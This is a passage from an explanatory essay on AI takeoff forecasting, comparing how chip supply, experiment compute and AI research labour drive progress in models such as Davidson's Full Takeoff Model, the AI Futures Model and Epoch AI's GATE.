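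The calculation assumes that Anthropic could obtain more chips at a constant cost. In practice it would have to buy scarce hardware or take chips from training and paying customers. If the cost of additional compute rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less of it, and AI labour would account for more of the gain. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the argument, reports that labour's share of the combined gain reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of another unit of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. That increase seems steep but not impossible during a chip shortage. Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's actual experiment compute, so the calculation models what the company should have done rather than measuring what it did.

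Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reaches a very different picture from the same doubling. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
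2. Algorithms come from labour and experiments in equal measure. If experiment compute has stayed on its old path, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But the second step assumes that experiment compute did not speed up, which Tadepalli disputes. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If experiment compute has risen in step with AI labour, researchers need to be only 2.5 times as productive, whatever the value of ρ. If experiment compute has stayed on its earlier trend, the production function implies that they need to be about 6 times as productive with ρ at 0, 8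 times at −0.2 and 14 times at −0.5, while at −1 no amount of labour would be enough.

METR's data could therefore help show how strong the bottleneck is if Anthropic disclosed how much compute it uses for experiments. A large speedup with little extra compute would rule out the more negative values of ρ. Without that disclosure, the public evidence is compatible with a strong bottleneck that Anthropic has so far avoided by adding chips.

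Neither account shows how fast research would go if the supply of chips stopped growing. On Tadepalli's assumptions, a 2.5-fold acceleration in algorithmic progress would have been only about 1.7-fold if experiment compute had followed its earlier trend. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic can expect many more chips in that year. Cotra's own extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year, also depends on experiments keeping up with the researchers.

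### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second measurement comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens.

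*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of models that OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the correct token now rises by about 17 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent before.

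The change is striking because standard scaling laws predict that the curve should flatten if compute grows steadily. Each tenfold increase in training compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before. Better algorithms or much larger training runs could each have made the line steeper, but the graph can't separate the two because it plots loss against date and doesn't show how much compute each model used.

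*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for the break in the trend that doesn't require AI to have done any of the research. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that had been available all along. The break coincides with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, only that other explanations should have to improve on it. It is a good explanation, since catching up would produce this kind of sudden break and would then end.

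Loss is an imperfect guide to capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

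OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but broader indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized in December that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Until someone tests this hypothesis, we should not treat a sevenfold acceleration in loss as a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress, and it is even weaker evidence of how much of that progress AI produced.

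## What takeoff models say if hardware growth slows

Software, chips and spending affect one another, so several groups have built models that simulate them together. In these models, slower hardware growth mostly delays the date when AI can do all intellectual work. What happens after that date depends more on whether software progress can keep accelerating with a limited supply of chips.

### The Full Takeoff Model

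Later models borrow a good deal from Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023. At each step it multiplies three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson then estimates how far this product has to rise to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of intellectual tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence for these figures is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would be a factor of about 90,000. The weak link between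 brain size and IQ in people suggests a factor of only about 100.

Davidson calls the crossing of this gap takeoff. It ends roughly where takeoff in the sense used so far begins, so "the approach" is a clearer name for it. He estimated its length in stages:

1. With people doing all the research, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first. Growth slows to about 2.5-fold once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. The approach then lasts about 8 years.
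2. A more careful treatment of human investment, with some extra bottlenecks, lengthens it to 12 years.
3. AI gradually takes over tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, which cuts it to 5 years.
4. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median was about 3 years, and 80 per cent of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Automation has such a large effect because people can move to the tasks AI can't do yet. If AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Davidson's best guess is that with unlimited AI workers, it rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³. By these estimates, automating half the tasks raises output 2- to 8-fold, and automating three-quarters raises it 4- to 64-fold.

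Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do everything. His main reason was that AI would multiply the labour going into software research more than tenfold.

### Davidson's treatment of hardware

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson fits the law of research returns to GPUs sold between 2006 and 2022. Computing per dollar grew by 28 per cent a year and cumulative research spending by 5.4 per cent, so r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is 5.2. He expected annual research spending to grow by 17 per cent a year once companies and governments recognised what AI was worth. If cumulative spending grew that fast, computing per dollar would double every nine months. But cumulative spending includes decades of past research, so its growth rate would take more than ten years to catch up with that of annual spending.

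The model also lowers r towards zero as computing per dollar nears physical limits. Davidson did not investigate how close those limits were, and he thought a new kind of hardware might improve faster than the current kind.

He tested which inputs mattered most by moving each from a cautious value to an aggressive one. The compute needed to train fully capable AI mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, how well researchers can work in parallel, and returns to software research. Returns to hardware research were not in the top seven. This suggests that a moderate error about chips would not change the result much, but the test is weaker evidence about what would happen if chips nearly stopped improving.

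Hardware growth in the median run looks too optimistic near the end. Computing per dollar doubles every 2.7 years five years before full automation, but every 0.3 years one year before. Even a very fast chip project takes nearly two years from design to installation, so that pace is hard to believe. But software doubles every 0.2 years by then, so keeping hardware at its earlier pace would remove about a third of the combined growth in software and computing per dollar during the last year. Takeoff would end more slowly, but still very fast.

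The model is now mainly of historical interest, because Davidson's assumed growth rates were too low. He guessed that world spending on AI chips would grow by about 22 per cent a year after the "wake up", but it has recently grown by about 70 per cent a year. He also assumed that software efficiency would double every two and a half years before the "wake up", but recent estimates are that it at least triples every year. His median date for AI that could do all intellectual work was 2043. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

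### The effect of a cut on the approach

In a simple example from Davidson, effective compute has to rise a millionfold while spending grows by 30 per cent a year, computing per dollar by 40 per cent and software by 40 per cent. These rates are continuously compounded, so they add up to 110 per cent, and the rise takes 13 years. Rerunning the example with computing per dollar growing by only 10 per cent a year gives 17 years, or 20 if chips stop improving altogether.

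The next table does the same for a 10,000-fold gap at more recent growth rates, with training budgets growing 3.5-fold a year, computing per dollar 1.4-fold and software efficiency threefold. It leaves out the speedup from automation.

| What happens | Years to cross the gap if software keeps its pace | Years if software slows in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| All three keep growing | 3.4 | 3.4 |
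| Computing per dollar slows to 10 per cent a year | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Training budgets stop growing | 6.4 | 16 |
| Both of these happen | 7.7 | 57 |

If budgets keep growing, slower progress in chips causes a delay of only a few months. The delay is longest if budgets are flat and software progress depends on having more compute each year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a theoretical model to argue that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. If that length now doubles every seven months, a tenfold increase would take nearly four years after the slowdown instead of just under two. The effect is this large only if software progress slows along with compute.

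The paper tests part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, task length rises with training compute along about the same line in both families. This is decent evidence that compute increases task length, but it doesn't show that researchers would find fewer software improvements if compute grew more slowly. Compute and software have improved together for years, so past trends can't easily separate their effects. The last column of the table is best read as a pessimistic limit.

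### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, models one leading AI company in three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace the company's whole coding staff. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves towards superintelligence.

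In outline, the equations are

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ research effort / (software efficiency)^β

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on computing power for experiments. The modellers' median value for ρ, the exponent that sets how severely compute limits throughput, is about −0.16. They are very unsure how severe this bottleneck is, and their 90 per cent range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200.

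The model uses a forecast of the company's computing power, and the modellers expect its growth to slow. The December 2025 version put a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the automated coder, about five years later than the group's previous model did. Slower expected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years, and counting experiment compute as an input to research, which the earlier model did not do, accounted for another.

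After full automation, the effect of hardware depends on research taste. With the modellers' median inputs, AI research would not keep accelerating if taste were the only thing improving, because each doubling of the research speedup would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In some of the others, progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

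With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 43 per cent chance within three years. He raised these figures to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and because AI companies could switch to research that needs less compute. The larger increase in the three-year figure makes sense, since some new chips and factories could arrive in that time.

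The forecasts have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In an update from summer 2026, the AI Futures Project added a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in spring 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

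The same update made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The model now simulates the leading company's training runs explicitly, because a better algorithm improves AI systems only after someone has trained one with it. This change also lets the group estimate the effects of policies that restrict computing power.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, AI chips, hardware and software research, and other capital to maximize consumption over time. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and the planner can invest some of the extra output in AI. Spending on AI therefore depends on how useful AI is, whereas Davidson set it using rules of thumb.

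Research improves hardware by the law of research returns, but a ceiling slows it down:

growth rate of H = unrestricted growth rate × (ln H_max − ln H) / (ln H_max − ln H₀)

Here H is computing per dollar, H₀ its starting value and H_max its ceiling. Because GATE's formula uses logarithms, it slows growth much earlier than a logistic curve does. Suppose the ceiling is 200 times the starting level, and computing per dollar would otherwise grow by 49 per cent a year. After ten years it would have risen 54-fold with no ceiling, 43-fold on a logistic curve and 16-fold in GATE.

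In GATE, hardware improvements apply only to newly bought chips, and about 30 per cent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The planner could buy more chips to make up for weaker ones, but the cost rises faster than the square of the rate of investment, to represent shortages of factories and equipment.

A separate limit for heat is based on Ho and colleagues' ceiling for chip efficiency and 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It allows 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, roughly 400 million times what the world's AI chips could do at the end of 2025, so it would hardly affect the early part of a takeoff. The AI Futures Project reports that with GATE's median settings, AI able to do all tasks arrives in 2034.

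### A later takeoff or a slower one

Before full automation, growth in effective compute depends heavily on budgets and chips, so slower hardware growth delays full automation and lengthens the period when AI can do much of people's work but not all of it. After full automation, the effect of slower hardware growth depends on how long the software loop, in which AI improves AI software, takes to run.

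Suppose that, once AI does all the research, the first doubling of research speed takes a month. If each later doubling is 20 per cent shorter than the one before, ten doublings take four and a half months. In that time, a stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year would increase by only 40 per cent, so stopping that growth would hardly matter. If each doubling is 20 per cent longer, as in the AI Futures Project's median case for taste alone, ten doublings take 26 months. The stock of chips would grow sevenfold over that period, enough to speed up research considerably, so slower hardware growth would slow takeoff as well as delay its start.

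### How many AI workers could start on the first day

The stock of chips at the start of takeoff sets the size of the first AI workforce:

number of workers = number of chips × operations per second per chip / operations per second per worker

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. (Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million would raise the results below by a third.) An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Davidson uses the same figure for the human brain, though he doubts how meaningful the concept is. If an AI worker needs as much computing as a brain, each H100 can run one, and the world's chips could run 15 million. Because they could work 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would work as many hours as about 63 million people.

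| Operations per second per worker | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 15 million | 150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 15 million workers | 150 million | 1.5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.5 million | 15 million | 150 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 150,000 | 1.5 million | 15 million |

A tenfold error in either figure changes the possible workforce tenfold, and the corners of the table differ by a factor of 10,000. But if the stock of chips and the efficiency of software both triple every year, the possible workforce grows ninefold a year, so a tenfold error shifts the date when it reaches a given size by only about a year.

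No company could use all these chips for research. Davidson assumed that up to 20 per cent of computing power would go to AI doing software research. At that share, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would run 340,000 AI researchers, and the world's chips would run 3 million. He estimated that tens of thousands of people were doing such research on leading AI systems.

With a severe compute bottleneck, though, even a tenfold error in the size of the workforce would make little difference to takeoff.

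Davidson's own estimate of the workforce was far larger, at about 10 trillion. He assumed that training such an AI would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms and that running it would take 10¹⁶ operations per second. Any set of chips able to finish that training run in a year could instead run about 3 trillion copies. If training needs far fewer operations, AI will arrive when the stock of chips is still much smaller. Davidson notes that if training takes less than about 10²⁸ operations, there might not be enough copies to speed up research significantly.

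### The hardware overhang

A delay could also make takeoff faster. If chips keep accumulating while researchers look for a missing idea, researchers can apply it to a huge stock of chips as soon as they find it. People call this unused potential a hardware overhang.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo says he suspects that takeoff will be extremely fast if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive. A great deal of computing power will have accumulated by then, he argues, and the first methods to work will probably waste much of it, which leaves room for quick improvements in software.

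With sales and the stock of H100-equivalents both growing 2.5-fold a year, a five-year delay would increase the stock about 100-fold. If chips nearly stopped improving but spending kept growing at the same rate, the stock would grow about 1.9-fold a year, or 25-fold over the five years. Saturation would therefore shrink the overhang but not remove it. However, if slow hardware growth itself causes the delay, the delay won't produce a surplus of chips.

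Davidson describes a related overhang, in which the chips exist but the largest training run uses only a small share of them. In 2023 he estimated that this share could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 it would have room to grow only 10- to 100-fold. A developer could cross a small gap very quickly just by using more of the available chips. Larger training runs now would use up that room earlier, but Davidson points out that they could also attract investment and bring advanced AI forward by years.

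One objection is that a late arrival is evidence that AI is hard to develop. In both Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model, early AI tends to go with a fast takeoff, because the conditions that make AI easier to build also make it easier to improve. Kokotajlo is unsure whether this correlation is right. It seems right if progress is slow because every step is hard, but less so if progress is slow because one idea is missing.

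The overhang also depends on continued chip purchases. If software stopped improving, AI companies might earn less than investors had hoped and cut their orders. At GATE's depreciation rate, the stock of chips would halve in about two years without new purchases. The argument therefore works best when AI is profitable enough to keep chip sales growing but still lacks something essential to doing research alone.

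A deliberate delay could create such a situation. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year over that decade, it would multiply almost 10,000-fold. A plan that restricted only software research would therefore risk a much faster takeoff if it later broke down.

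### Objections to compute-centred models

Nobody knows how much effective compute AI needs to do all intellectual work. When Davidson lowered his median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ operations, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033 and the approach shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years. The AI Futures Project extrapolates measured abilities instead of comparing AI with the brain. Its 2026 update uses three measures: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three give similar dates for an automated coder, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

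Extrapolating from a few years of data also makes the forecast depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A commenter on a critique by titotal, a pseudonymous critic of the models behind *AI 2027*, found that how much easier or harder each doubling of task length gets was still a crucial input in the newer model. Kokotajlo's own test supports this: replacing his accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent models, the exponential gave 2030. The speedup method is a good response to this problem because its result depends less on the curve, but it relies partly on surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains.

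Data are another gap in these models. Davidson's model and GATE leave out training data and practice environments, and the AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. In the 2025 forecast, Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of this gap and partly to allow for unknown mistakes. All three models limit what extra researchers can achieve, but the strength of that limit is mostly a guess.

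Some critics doubt that forecasters should adjust for compute. One commenter on the AI Futures Model argued that a straight line plotted against calendar time would predict AI progress better than one plotted against effective compute, until either investment stops or AI greatly speeds up research. In the commenter's data, Moore's law had tracked calendar time slightly more closely than it tracked cumulative investment. Another commenter replied that if a collapse in investment would break the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. This reply is convincing for AI, where training compute has grown about fivefold a year and that growth could slow abruptly, but how much AI progress would slow as a result remains uncertain.

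The models are hard to check because they are complex. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without the fully automated coding and superhuman research taste that drive the AI Futures Project's faster forecasts. The result therefore depends less on a strong software feedback loop, but it still depends on compute growing at its current rate.
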